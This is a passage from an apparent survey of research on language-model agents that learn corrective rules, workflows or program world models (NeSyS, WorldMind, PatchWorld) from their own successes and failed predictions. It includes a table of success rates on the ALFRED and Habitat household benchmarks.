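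In one run on PlanCraft, NeSyS learned the rules with 150 calls to GPT-5-mini, which cost less than a dollar. But Zhao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for every environment, describing its format and giving example rules with code, so NeSyS needs more written guidance per environment than WALL-E.

It also showed that using a fine-tuned Llama to look one step ahead in WebShop did not improve an agent's average reward, another case of an uncorrected world model failing to help. Adding the learned rules raised the reward from 0.28 to 0.33 over 100 sessions.

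*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldMind, which needs less preparation. When the agent chooses an action, it also predicts the result, and a language model summarises the states before and after the action. If the prediction contradicts the actual result, the model writes a corrective rule in English. It also writes short workflows based on successful attempts. For a new task, the agent retrieves the most relevant rules and workflows. The table gives success rates on two household benchmarks.

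| What the agent could use | ALFRED, GPT-3.5 | ALFRED, GPT-4.1-mini | Habitat, GPT-3.5 | Habitat, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.4% | 41.2% | 43.6% | 41.6% |
| Rules from wrong predictions | 42.4% | 46.4% | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| Workflows from successes | 44.8% | 48.8% | 47.2% | 48.4% |
| Both | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.8% | 50.8% |

The workflows helped more than the rules in all four columns of Ren and colleagues' table, although they credit the rules with the larger effect on success. Learning what tends to work was therefore at least as useful as correcting the world model. Rules and workflows collected by one model also helped the other. GPT-4.1-mini did better on Habitat with GPT-3.5's collection (54.2%) than with its own (50.8%).

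Bad entries hurt performance here too. In a separate test, removing the step that checks for a real contradiction lowered the average share of subgoals completed from 58.9% to 33.9%, below the 45.0% the agent completed with no memory.

WorldMind replaces WALL-E's conversion scripts with summaries written by a language model, which removes one manual job. It still depends on ready-made actions and on an environment where failure does no damage.

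Other systems learn a complete program instead of correcting a language model. The agent in *Memento 3* (2026) keeps a rulebook in English, compiles it into code, and checks the code against everything it has observed. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a Python world model from recorded attempts and repair it wherever its predictions fail. They keep a repair only if it improves predictions on separate recordings. The programs make predictions without calling a language model, and an agent that used them to look one step ahead succeeded 76.4% of the time on average across seven text environments.

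PatchWorld requires each program to contain five functions specified by people, such as one for reading an observation and one for predicting the effect of an action. The language model writes all five and chooses how to represent the state. It also writes the text conversion, for which WALL-E needed a hand-written script in ALFWorld.
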